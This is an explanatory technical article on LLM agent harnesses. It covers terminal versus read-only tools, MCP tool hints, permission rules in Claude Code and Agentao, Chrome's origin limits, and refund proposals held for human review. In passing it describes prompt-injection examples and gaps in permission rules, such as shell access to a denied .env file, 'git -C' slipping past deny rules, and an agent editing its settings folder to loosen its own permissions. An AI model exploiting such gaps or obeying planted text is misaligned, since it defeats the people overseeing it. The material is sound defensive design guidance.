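# Terminal and non-terminal tools in LLM agent loops, and human review of actions with side effects

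## The agent loop, tools and side effects

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines an LLM with an ordinary computer program, called the harness, that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as looking up an order, running a command or sending an email. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

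Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which of its actions need review. In one design, the agent can call read-only tools as often as the task requires. To change anything in the outside world, it has to call a terminal tool, which ends its run and returns a structured description of the proposed action. A person, another model or a fixed rule then approves or rejects the proposal before anything is carried out.

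### The loop

A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model. The developer writes a name, a description and a list of arguments for it, and the model sees only those, never the code behind them. To use the tool, the model puts a tool call in its reply: a small piece of structured data with the tool's name and values for its arguments. The harness runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which may then ask for another tool. This cycle is the agent loop, and one pass through it, from a request to a final output, is a run. In pseudocode:

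```
def run(request):
    messages = [request]
    for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
        reply = model(messages, tool_descriptions)   # the model asks
        messages.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text                        # final answer
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            result = execute(call)                   # the harness acts
            messages.append(result)
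    return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present almost the same loop for controlling robots and note that coding agents use it too. Their version executes one tool call per step because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict. Software agents often request several calls in one reply.

A typical run is the security review described in *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents framework. The model uses tools to list the files, read the application's main file, and then read the database module, where it finds a flaw. It searches the code to see how far the flaw spreads, gets back 12 places, and writes its report. The run consists of four tool calls and one final answer, and the model chooses each later call after seeing the previous result.

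The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness keeps everything the agent has learned during a run in a list, `messages`. The context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, limits the length of this list. Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

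In the pseudocode, a run stops when a reply contains no tool call or when the step limit runs out. Real harnesses have more stopping conditions. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also stops when the model calls a special completion tool, and after three consecutive failed attempts to recover from an error. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds the user's Stop button and a cap on spending, and argues that the harness should record exactly one reason why each run ended. Otherwise, the history doesn't show whether a run finished or failed.

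### The model asks, the harness acts

Only the `execute(call)` line in the pseudocode can send an email or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other code performs the operation. Joshi treats the model as untrusted for the same reason and calls its reply "a request, not a decision."

Developers can enforce permissions in that gap between request and execution. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may put permission checks, policy rules, argument validation or a wait for human approval there. All of these are ordinary code, and the wording of the model's reply doesn't change what they do. By contrast, an instruction such as "never refund more than €100" in the model's prompt is just more text in `messages`, which the model will probably follow but isn't forced to.

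In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asks for an order to be refunded to a Mastercard. The model requests the refund, but before running it, the harness compares the destination with the order's recorded payment history. The Mastercard isn't there, so the harness drops the call and returns the reason to the model without ending the loop. The model explains the restriction, the customer agrees to a refund to the original gift card, and the second request goes through.

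*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the principle to approvals. The harness checks the company's own database for the facts that a policy depends on, and the model cannot write approval records. Planting a note in the data that the customer has already approved therefore has no effect on the check.

A planted note like this is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may then follow them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV with invisible text telling a screening system to approve the candidate. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, LLMs inherently do not distinguish between instructions and data. A harness does distinguish between them, at least for the calls that pass through it.

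The harness does not enforce permissions for every tool, so its coverage has to be checked tool by tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the result usually exists before the developer's program sees the model's request. A developer who wants to refuse such a call has to leave the tool switched off beforehand. Codex has a similar gap in its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. Bolin writes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user connects from outside have to supply their own guardrails.

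### Two questions about every tool

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context, such as a sent email or an altered record. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tool that adds two numbers, which has no side effects, with one that commits a file to GitHub. Whether a tool has side effects does not depend on whether it uses the network. A web search contacts an outside service but is meant to change nothing there, while the tools that Law and colleagues built run entirely in the local workspace and have side effects because they write to a table that later answers depend on.

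A read-only tool is meant to return information without changing anything. Harnesses already treat these tools differently, mostly for speed rather than safety. Joshi reports that many harnesses start a read-only call before the model has finished its reply, which saves seconds. If the connection then drops and the harness has to request the reply again, the read runs twice and wastes a little work. A refund that ran twice would cost the shop money, so calls with side effects wait until the reply is complete.

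The other question is what happens to the loop after the call. With a non-terminal tool, the result goes back to the model and the loop continues. A terminal tool ends the loop. Two extra lines in the pseudocode are enough to add terminal tools:

```
            result = execute(call)
            if call.tool in TERMINAL_TOOLS:
                return result                        # the model gets no further turn
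            messages.append(result)
```

The agent framework Letta uses "terminal" in this sense. Its *Creating Tool Rules* describes a `TerminalToolRule`, which stops the agent after it calls the tool, and a `ContinueToolRule`, which requires the agent to continue. Neither rule concerns side effects, and the example tool for `TerminalToolRule` rolls a twenty-sided die.

"Terminal" also has an older meaning in computing, the text window for typing commands, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, covers agents that work through the command line and distinguishes the terminal, which carries text in and out, from the shell, which interprets commands. A terminal tool is unrelated to either. A tool that runs shell commands is nearly always non-terminal, because the model needs to see the output.

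Putting the two questions together gives four combinations:

| | The loop continues | The loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool only reads** | `search_orders` finds an order and returns it to the model | `roll_d20` rolls a die and the run is over |
| **The tool writes, or proposes a write** | `issue_refund` pays the customer and reports back to the model | `close_ticket` closes the case, or `propose_refund` asks a person to decide, and the run is over |

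Tools that only read and tools that write can each sensibly end the loop or let it continue. People often merge the two questions, probably because the consequential step in a task tends to come last. On the forum of LangChain, another agent framework, the developer eric-burel, in *Prevent last LLM call after tool calls*, asks for a way to send a tool's output straight to the user, because the output is already complete and another pass through the model would add nothing. If that tool only fetches data, it reads and ends the loop. A coding agent normally writes and continues. Bolin remarks that the main output of such an agent is often the code it edits along the way, and that its closing message is little more than a notice that it has finished.

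The bottom right cell holds two quite different tools. `close_ticket` makes its change and then ends the loop, so the ticket is already closed by the time anyone looks. Ending the loop therefore protects nothing by itself. `propose_refund` is safer because it pays no one, and ending the loop keeps the model from acting as though the payment had gone through. The design that concerns us pairs `propose_refund` with the tools in the top left cell, so the model can read information and continue the loop, then end it by proposing a refund.

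Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent for a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent may query temperature data freely and run simulations. The only real intervention the harness allows is a reversible command that lowers the power within fixed limits. If any check fails, the agent makes no change, writes a short explanation and passes the case to a human.

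### One support agent with two refund tools

A customer support agent for an online shop might have three read-only tools. `read_ticket` returns the customer's message, `search_orders` searches the shop's order database, and `fetch_url` returns the text of a web page, such as the shop's refund policy. For refunds, the developer gives the agent one of two tools. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays the refund. `propose_refund` takes the same arguments plus a reason, moves no money, and ends the loop with a request for a person to decide.

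The first version resembles a test environment in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on the mistakes that LLM judges miss when they grade agents. Its `issue_refund` tool checks that the order exists, that the shop has not already refunded it, and that the amount is positive and within the order total, but not whether the customer is entitled to the money. In four of the environment's six scenarios, the agent should escalate the case because the refund window has passed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded the order. The tool's checks would stop only the last of these. They would also allow a full refund in the scenario where the shop is owed a restocking fee.

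Suppose a customer wants a refund for a pair of headphones she bought for €120 twelve days ago. The policy page allows refunds within 30 days, less a 10% restocking fee, so she should get €108.

With `issue_refund`, the model first calls `read_ticket` to get the customer's request, then `search_orders` to find the order, price and date. It calls `fetch_url` on the policy page and finds the 30-day limit but misses the fee. Then it calls `issue_refund` for €120. The harness runs its checks, which all pass, and sends the payment. The result goes back to the model, whose fifth and last reply tells the customer that €120 is on its way. The shop has refunded €12 too much, and no one had a chance to notice the mistake.

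With `propose_refund`, the first three steps are the same, including the mistake. The fourth reply calls `propose_refund` for €120 with the reason "within the 30-day window", the harness returns that proposal as the output of the run, and the loop ends. A person can then see the order, the amount and the reason on a screen before any money moves. If they know about the fee, they can reject the request. If they approve it without checking, the shop loses the same €12, so the benefit depends entirely on how well people review the proposals.

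The drawback is that the run in the second version ended before the payment was made, so the model never saw the result. In the first version it did, and if the payment had failed, it could have tried something else or told the customer. In the second, a person or other software has to make the payment and then write to the customer.

The agent can also affect the customer without using a tool. Instead of calling `propose_refund`, the model can finish with a plain text answer, and if the harness passes final answers straight to the customer, that answer could promise her €120. In the *trajectory-judge* environment, the text of a reply has no effect on the simulated shop, but a real shop might have to honour the promise.

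## Sorting tools by what they change

The shop's support agent had four tools, so its developer could decide by hand which ones needed a person's approval. A coding agent may have dozens, including some from companies the user knows nothing about and usually at least one that accepts any shell command the model writes. The harness has to decide whether to run each call, ask a reviewer or refuse it, based on a label attached to the tool, the call's arguments or its destination.

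### Labels on the tool

One common set of labels belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools. In MCP, a server offers tools, such as a calendar or a database search, and a client inside the harness fetches the list. Since March 2025, whoever writes the server can also attach four yes-or-no hints about what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol's Python library defines them like this:

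| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

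`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for a tool that isn't read-only. Under the defaults, a client should treat a tool with no hints as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and its changelog lists no change to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the shop, `search_orders` would be read-only with a closed world, because it only searches the shop's own database. `fetch_url` would be read-only with an open world. `issue_refund` is not read-only, and its author should leave `destructiveHint` at true because the shop may not get the money back. It could also have `idempotentHint: true`, because it does not refund the same order twice.

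Each hint can inform a different decision. In a post on annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggest that a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check more carefully for planted instructions in an open-world tool's output. When the post appeared in March 2026, many servers still shipped without hints, clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults, and no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

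The bigger problem is that the server's author writes the labels, and a malicious author can mark a tool read-only when it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

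Because the defaults already assume the worst, a client that follows them loses only convenience when it ignores hints from an untrusted server. According to the same post, however, most clients trust all servers the user has installed equally.

In Grida's *Tools*, a set of design rules for an agent runtime, a tool declares the effect of each action, and a permission policy owned by the host application decides whether the action may run. The policy can consider the call itself as well as the declared effect.

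### Rules on the arguments

A label covers every call to a tool, but the same tool can be harmless with one argument and dangerous with another. For example, most people would let a coding agent use a file editor on an ordinary source file without asking, but would want to know before it used the editor on `.env`, where developers usually keep passwords and access keys.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users sort rules into allow, ask and deny lists. Each rule is a tool name, optionally followed by a pattern for the argument in parentheses. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A user who puts `Edit` on the allow list and `Edit(**/.env)` on the ask list therefore lets the agent edit any file without approval, except files called `.env`. Because of this order, ask and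 allow rules can't make exceptions to a deny rule. If a deny rule covers every `aws` command, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

Users often create these rules without noticing. When Claude Code prompts for approval of a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for similar commands in that project. For a file edit, the same choice lasts only until the session ends.

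Anthropic keeps a list of protected paths, including `.git` and `.claude`. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to these paths, even if the user's allow list permits them, unless the user has made its bypass mode available. The `.claude` folder holds Claude Code's project settings, so an agent that could edit it freely might loosen its own permissions.

An argument rule compares text, so it works only to the extent that the text determines the effect. A file name can belong to a symbolic link, which points to another file, so a check on the name alone can miss an edit outside the permitted folders. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code follows the link and asks the user for approval if the real file is outside those folders.

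Allowing a call because of one argument is also riskier than blocking it because of one. Claude Code accepts deny and ask rules on any simple parameter of a built-in tool, but not allow rules, because, according to Anthropic, one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. The deny and ask rules still miss calls where the model leaves out the parameter.

In the shop, the obvious argument rule would let refunds up to €20 run without review and require a person to approve larger ones. This is sensible, but it checks each call separately, so an agent that had misread the policy page could send 50 wrong refunds of €19 without triggering the rule. To catch that, the harness itself would have to keep a running total.

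More than one tool may also have access to the same file. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont distinguishes the built-in file tools from the shell and the programs it starts, and warns that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. The developer Pete Freitag gives the example of a user who denies the file-reading tool access to `.env`. The agent can still use the shell to print the file, so the rules for shell commands, or the person answering the prompt, would have to stop it.

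### Rules on the destination

A browser agent's tools are harder to sort. They include clicking and typing, and a click can open a menu or buy a car. Neither the tool's name nor its arguments, which may be just a position on the screen, show which of these a click will do, but the browser can identify the website.

Google built the protections for Chrome's agent around the difference between reading a site and acting on it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that sorts origins into two sets for each task. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to keep sites apart. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model anything from other origins, including frames embedded in a permitted page, such as advertisements.

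If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. An instruction planted on the recipe page could not make the agent post a comment there or open the user's webmail. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task, and Chrome keeps untrusted web content away from that function so that a malicious page can't use planted text to get its origin approved.

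Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. Even the complete division can't separate actions within a site, and the grocer's site contains both the "add to basket" button and the "pay" button. Chrome therefore adds confirmations for particular steps. The agent has to ask before it visits certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, and it is supposed to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. The site lists are fixed rules, but recognising a purchase can require a model's judgement. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that, in tests from early 2026, the separation between sites in several agentic browsers was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

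The three methods combine easily. For the shop, a harness might use:

```
def decide(call):
    if call.tool in {"read_ticket", "search_orders"}:   # label
        return "run"
    if call.tool == "issue_refund":                     # argument
        return "run" if call.amount <= 20 else "ask"
    if call.tool == "fetch_url":                        # destination
        return "run" if host(call.url) == "shop.example" else "ask"
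    return "ask"                                        # anything else
```

A web server can redirect a request to another address, so a page on `shop.example` could send `fetch_url` elsewhere after the destination check has passed. The harness needs to repeat the check at every redirect.

### Claude Code's tiers and Agentao's modes

Claude Code is a useful worked case because Anthropic has published the order in which it sorts calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

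1. **Tools that cannot modify state.** These include reading files, searching text and navigating code, and they run at once. So does anything that matches a user's own allow rules, with exceptions for very broad ones.
2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code writes to files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the changes afterwards through version control, the system that records each change to the code.
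3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web fetches, tools from outside services, the launch of further agents and file operations outside the project all go to a second model, which allows or blocks them.

The second and third tiers depart from a simple split between reading and writing. The second tier allows edits to source files without asking, even though they have side effects, because they are easy to see and undo and a coding agent that had to ask about every edit would hardly be worth using. The third tier includes web fetches, which Anthropic leaves off the safe list even though they are nominally reads.

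The second tier skips review because version control lets the user see bad edits, but this works only if the user looks before the edited file runs. For example, an agent could change a test script inside the project without a check and then run the project's tests, which looks like an ordinary command. Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to consider what a script contains when the agent has written it, so the protection here comes from the third tier.

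These tiers apply in auto mode, which Anthropic now uses by default for interactive terminal sessions. The user can switch to another mode, and the harness sorts individual calls within the chosen mode. In Manual mode, file edits also need approval, as do shell commands outside a built-in read-only set. The `acceptEdits` mode allows edits in the working folder and a few shell commands for managing files there, including `rm`, which deletes them. In plan mode, the agent may explore, but edits normally stay blocked until the user approves a plan.

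Agentao, an open-source harness meant for embedding in other applications, has a similar arrangement. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, define four modes:

| Mode | Runs freely | Asks first | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | Safe reading and search | | Every tool not marked read-only |
| workspace-write | Controlled file edits | Broad shell or network actions | Destructive commands |
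| full-access | Ordinary tools | | High-risk actions that fail its checks |
| plan | Planning and safe inspection | | Writes to files or memory, and changes to tasks |

The modes are only presets, and Agentao checks other rules before applying them. It first refuses any action on a fixed list of unsafe ones. If the session is in read-only mode, it next refuses any tool that lacks the read-only flag. It then applies the current run's bans, then the host application's rules, and finally the mode's rules. The run's bans come before the host's and the mode's rules so that a broad allow rule in either can't override them.

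Read-only mode relies entirely on the flag, which is set for each tool, not each call. If the shell tool isn't marked read-only, the mode blocks even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. A tool that can write will still be able to in this mode if someone has marked it read-only by mistake.

### Shells and code interpreters

No single label fits a shell tool, because its effect depends on the command it runs. `ls` changes nothing, while `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder except hidden files. The same is true of a tool that runs Python code.

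Users who grow tired of prompts often write a rule that allows every command starting with `python`. This permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start any other program. Claude Code honours such a rule in Manual mode. When it enters auto mode, it drops the rule, along with blanket permission for the shell, similar rules for other interpreters such as `node` and `ruby`, and rules that let package managers run scripts, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip review. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete.

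The alternative to trusting the first word is to read the whole command. Claude Code has a built-in set of shell commands that it regards as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `find`, and runs them without a prompt in Manual mode. Its list of exceptions gives a good idea of how difficult this is:

- `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them and with `-exec` it runs another program on them.
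- The shell replaces an unquoted `*` with the names of the files in the folder. If one of those files happens to be called `-delete`, its name turns into an option. Claude Code therefore asks when `*` appears in a command that has any option capable of writing.
- `ps` lists running programs. With the option `e` it also prints their environment variables, where programs often keep access keys.
- Moving to another folder and running `git` there can execute scripts stored in that folder, so the harness asks about the combination even though both parts only read.

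Claude Code also splits chained commands, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another that follows `&&`. It asks the user for approval if it can't parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

User-written allow rules for commands tend to match too much, and deny rules match too little. `Bash(git *)` permits more than version control, because `git` accepts an option that makes it run any program the caller names. `Bash(devbox run *)`, meant for a tool that sets up development environments, allows any command placed after `run`, including one that deletes files. A ban on commands that begin with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule of this sort isn't a security boundary around the program.

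Rules that restrict destinations have the same problem in a shell. To let the agent download only from GitHub, a user might allow `curl http://github.com/ *`, where `curl` is a program that fetches web addresses. This rule doesn't match the same download over `https` or with an option before the address. A looser rule would also have to account for redirects and for addresses stored in a variable, which don't appear in the command's text. Anthropic recommends blocking `curl` and similar programs and allowing the separate web-fetching tool for particular domains. Where the restriction has to hold, it also recommends a sandbox, whose network limits apply however the model writes the command.

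### Reads that change something, and tools that change later

By convention, a GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page, doesn't change anything on the server. Websites don't have to follow this convention, and many confirmation and unsubscribe links take effect as soon as someone opens them. If a customer's ticket contained a cancellation link that worked this way, the support agent could cancel the subscription just by calling `fetch_url` to see what the link was about. The developer who marked `fetch_url` as read-only was right about the tool's own code, but the effect depends on a server the developer doesn't control.

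A request also sends information out, because whoever runs the server can read any data contained in the address. Opening `example.com/?card=1234` sends the number to `example.com`. Chrome's protections include a fixed check that restricts the addresses the model composes to known, public ones. The four MCP hints describe this risk only indirectly. A tool that is both read-only and open-world might leak data, but its `readOnlyHint` is still true, so a client that skips the dialog for read-only tools will skip it here.

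The opposite error is to combine actions that need different labels in one tool. If an `orders` tool has an `action` argument that can be `view` or `cancel`, an honest author has to mark the whole tool as destructive, and users will see an approval prompt every time the agent looks something up. One remedy is to split it into two tools. Another would be for the server to supply a label for each call, and a Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether such runtime annotations belong in the protocol.

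Tools can also change after someone has sorted them, because an MCP server may alter its list of tools at any time. In the current specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when the list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A harness can also store a copy of each tool's definition and ask the user again when the definition changes. This catches a new description or hint but not new code behind an unchanged definition, and the code is the easiest thing to change in a tool on someone else's server. For a guarantee, the maintainers' post on annotations points to network controls and sandboxes.

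### Tools that nobody has sorted

Eventually, a developer will add a tool and forget to label what it does. The harness can then either run the tool without approval or ask a person first. If it asks unnecessarily, someone will notice and fix the label, but a write that runs without approval may go unnoticed until the damage turns up.

Agentao runs such a tool without confirmation in at least one case. If no rule has matched by the last step of its procedure, it checks whether the tool has a flag requiring confirmation and allows the call if not. The read-only and plan modes catch many writes before that step, but in full-access mode a tool will generally run if its author carelessly left out the flag.

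The German company Netresearch started from a similar default and partly reversed it within a month. It develops nr-llm, an extension that adds LLM features to the website system TYPO3, and publishes its design decisions. Netresearch's *ADR-084*, dated 18 July 2026, introduced opt-in approvals, with the loop pausing only for tools marked as needing a person's consent. All 41 tools in the product at the time were read-only, so the choice did not affect them.

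Netresearch's *ADR-134* (2026) recorded the flaw on 9 August. Each tool could also declare its effect on the world, and the software used that declaration for its audit log and for deciding whether to retry a failed call, but not for deciding whether a call needed approval. A tool declared as writing data and unsafe to repeat could still run unattended unless its author had also added the approval marker. No tool in the product had ever used the marker, which appeared only in two pieces of test code.

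Since that decision, a built-in tool that declares a write pauses for approval automatically, whether or not the write is safe to repeat. Netresearch preferred the effect declaration because it is part of the tool's code and no administrator can change it. A tool author who declared a write as a read to avoid the approval prompt would also corrupt the audit log and the retry logic. Two built-in tools that write have been added since, and both pause for approval.

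The check looks for a declared write, so it would let through a built-in tool that has no declaration. A rule of "needs approval unless declared read-only" would stop that tool. Netresearch relies on an automated test of its built-in tools to keep undeclared ones from getting through, which is reasonable for code it writes itself.

Netresearch's harness requires approval for every call to a tool on an outside MCP server until the person who connects the server switches approval off for the whole server. A missing or unreadable setting counts as "required". The harness can't inspect these tools' code and assumes for other purposes that all of them write, even a plain search. It doesn't use that assumption for approvals, because every outside call would then pause the agent, with no way to switch approval off. The harness stores and displays the server's `readOnlyHint` but doesn't use it to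 decide on approval, because Netresearch holds that a remote server must not affect its own authorisation.

The record lists the drawbacks of the strict default. An update can halt an integration that used to run unattended. Netresearch wrote a migration to exempt existing servers but removed it because the migration couldn't distinguish a setting an operator had chosen from one the update had just created. The switch also covers a whole server, so if the server offers both a search and a delete, the operator must either approve every search or let deletions run without approval.

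## Tools that end the loop with a proposal

Once the harness can identify which calls have side effects, the developer has to decide what happens to the loop when the model makes one. A call to `propose_refund` ends the run, and the harness returns the call as a proposal. Agent frameworks have several settings that end a run at a particular tool, and it is easy to pick one that ends the run only after the refund has been paid.

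### Three ways to end a run

Most runs end with a reply that contains no tool call. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, treats a reply as the final output if it has text of the desired type and no tool calls, according to the documentation page *Running agents*. If the model writes "I'll check the policy" and calls `fetch_url` in the same reply, the loop continues.

Plain text has no structure for the harness to check, so a broken answer can pass for a finished one. Pydantic's *Output*, which documents how runs end in the Python framework Pydantic AI, notes that text cut off by the model's token limit becomes the run's output like any other text. Structured data cut off partway usually fails to parse, and the framework raises an error.

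A tool call can also end a run. In OpenAI's library, the model normally gets each tool's result back, but OpenAI's *Agents* describes settings that change this. `stop_on_first_tool` makes the first tool's output the final answer, and `StopAtTools` does the same for tools the developer names. Developers can also write their own function to decide whether the run ends. The documentation's example ends the run if a weather tool's output contains "sunny".

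All of these settings act after the tool has run. If the shop's developer puts `issue_refund` on the `StopAtTools` list, the harness pays the €120 and then ends the loop. This saves a model call, but the refund is paid before anyone can review it. When the model requests several tools in one reply, the library runs them all even with `stop_on_first_tool` and keeps the first result, so an email sent by the second tool still goes out.

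The remaining way is to end the run without executing the call. In Pydantic AI, the developer can give the agent an output type, such as a `RefundProposal` with fields for the order and the amount. The framework presents this type to the model as an output tool whose arguments are those fields. When the model calls the tool, the framework checks the arguments, ends the run and returns the arguments as data. In Vercel's AI SDK, the developer defines a tool without an `execute` function. According to AI SDK's *Loop Control*, the loop stops when the model calls this tool because there is nothing to run, and the program can read the arguments from the unexecuted call.

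| How the run ends | Example | The refund when the loop has ended |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers in text | A reply with no tool call | Not paid, though the text may have promised it |
| A tool runs and its output is final | `issue_refund` on the `StopAtTools` list | Paid |
| The harness captures the call as data | `RefundProposal` as output type, or a tool with no `execute` function | Not paid, and a proposal is waiting |

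Only a captured call leaves a reviewer something to decide. In code, it can look almost the same as a call that pays:

```python
# Pays the customer, then ends the run
Agent(model, tools=[search_orders, fetch_url], output_type=issue_refund)

# Ends the run and returns the proposal as data
Agent(model, tools=[search_orders, fetch_url], output_type=RefundProposal)
```

Pydantic AI accepts functions as well as data types here, and it runs a function when the model calls it. A payment function would be a particularly bad choice if the program streams the reply (processes it as it arrives), because the framework then calls the function for each partial version of the output as well as the final one. Pydantic tells developers to check a flag before doing anything with side effects. Similarly, in the AI SDK, the stop condition `hasToolCall('issue_refund')` ends the loop after the step in which the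 tool was called, so if the tool has an `execute` function, the refund has already gone through.

A tool without an `execute` function can still run, because other code may have the real function. In *Human-in-the-Loop*, a chapter of a tutorial on building a coding agent, the model receives tools without `execute` functions, while the agent's own loop keeps the working versions. The loop asks the user about each call, runs it if the user agrees, and stops if not. Whether a captured call is safe therefore depends on the code that receives it.

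### Which exits to offer

A support case can end in a refund, a replacement, no action or a transfer to a person. The developer can write a separate terminal tool for each outcome, or a single one with an `action` field.

Pydantic AI turns each output type into its own output tool, because simpler schemas make a correct reply more likely. In the shop, `propose_refund` would require an amount, and `propose_replacement` would require a product number and a delivery address. If one tool covered both, all three fields would have to be optional, and the developer would need extra rules to catch a replacement with no address.

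A single tool that ends the loop works well when the choice needs no further details. Pydantic gives the example of sorting a customer's message into refund, replace or escalate, with a short description of each for the model. But the helper in this example also accepts functions as options, and choosing one runs it. In another Pydantic example, choosing "login" clicks the login button.

The model should also be unable to end the loop with plain text, or it could still promise the customer €120. In Pydantic AI, leaving text off the list of output types forces the model to use one of the others. In the AI SDK, `toolChoice: 'required'` makes the model call a tool at every step, so it can finish only by calling an exit tool. OpenAI's library has a similar setting, but by default it resets to "auto" after a tool call so that the model doesn't get stuck calling tools forever. Unless the developer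 turns the reset off, the agent could answer in text after its first search.

If `propose_refund` is the only tool that ends the loop, an agent that should escalate a case, as in most of the *trajectory-judge* scenarios, has to propose a bad refund or keep searching until it reaches the step limit. The shop's agent therefore needs two more exits, `no_action` and `hand_to_person`, each of which requires a reason.

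Pydantic's examples routinely let an agent end its run by reporting failure. An agent that writes database queries can return an `SQLFailure` with an explanation, but its description limits it to cases where no change to the query would help. Without that limit, giving up may be the easiest way to finish. A routing agent that can only pass questions to the database agent returns a `RouterFailure` when a user asks how to fly from Amsterdam to Mexico City.

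The framework can also accept `None` as an output. This is convenient for an agent that does all its work through tools and has nothing to add, but in most configurations an empty reply then counts as `None`. The shop couldn't tell whether the model had decided to do nothing or had just produced nothing, so `no_action` should require a reason. Strands Agents has an experimental `stop` tool that ends the loop with a message and caps the message's length, so a runaway model can't fill the conversation history. That would be enough for `hand_to_person`, but a refund needs more structure than a message alone provides.

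### What a proposal contains

A reviewer has to be able to judge the action without redoing the agent's work, and a program has to be able to carry it out without interpreting prose. For a refund, the following fields are enough:

```python
class Evidence(BaseModel):
    call_id: str               # the tool call that returned the text
    quote: str                 # the text, word for word

class RefundProposal(BaseModel):
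    order_id: str              # target
    current_state: OrderState  # paid, already refunded, time of reading
    refund_cents: int          # change
    reason: str
    evidence: list[Evidence]
```

A correct proposal for the €120 headphones would look like this:

| Field | Content | Best supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Order 4417 | The model, checked against the database |
| Current state | €120 paid, nothing refunded, read at 10:42 | The harness, from the database |
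| Change | Refund €108 | The model |
| Reason | "Bought 12 days ago, inside the 30-day window, less the 10% fee" | The model |
| Evidence | The order record and the policy's sentences on the window and the fee | The model, with the quotes checked by the harness |

The current state shows the reviewer what the refund will change. It also lets the program that pays the refund check whether the order has since changed, for example because a colleague has already refunded it. If the model wrote this field, any mistake it made in reading the order would look to the reviewer like a fact.

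In Pydantic AI, a tool can submit the run's final output itself, so the model doesn't have to fill in such fields. The framework validates this output like any other. In the documentation's example, the model calls `build_invoice` with an order number. The tool looks up the customer's ID and the prices, adds up the total and submits the invoice. The run ends without another model request, and the model can't mistype a long ID. The shop could do the same with a tool that takes the order number, amount, reason and evidence from the model and reads the rest from the database.

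The schema has no field for the model's confidence, so the application can't automatically pay refunds that score above 0.8 and send the others to a person. Pydantic advises against acting on such a score, because a model's scores for its own output aren't calibrated across models, prompts or days, and a confident mistake passes the threshold. A developer who wants to use scores, for example to order a review queue, should first measure how often outputs at each score are right.

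**Validation and retry.** A captured call ends the run only if its arguments are valid. If `refund_cents` contains the word "full", Pydantic AI sends the error back to the model and the loop continues. By default it allows one retry. If the retry is also invalid, the run fails with an error, and the shop should pass the case to a person.

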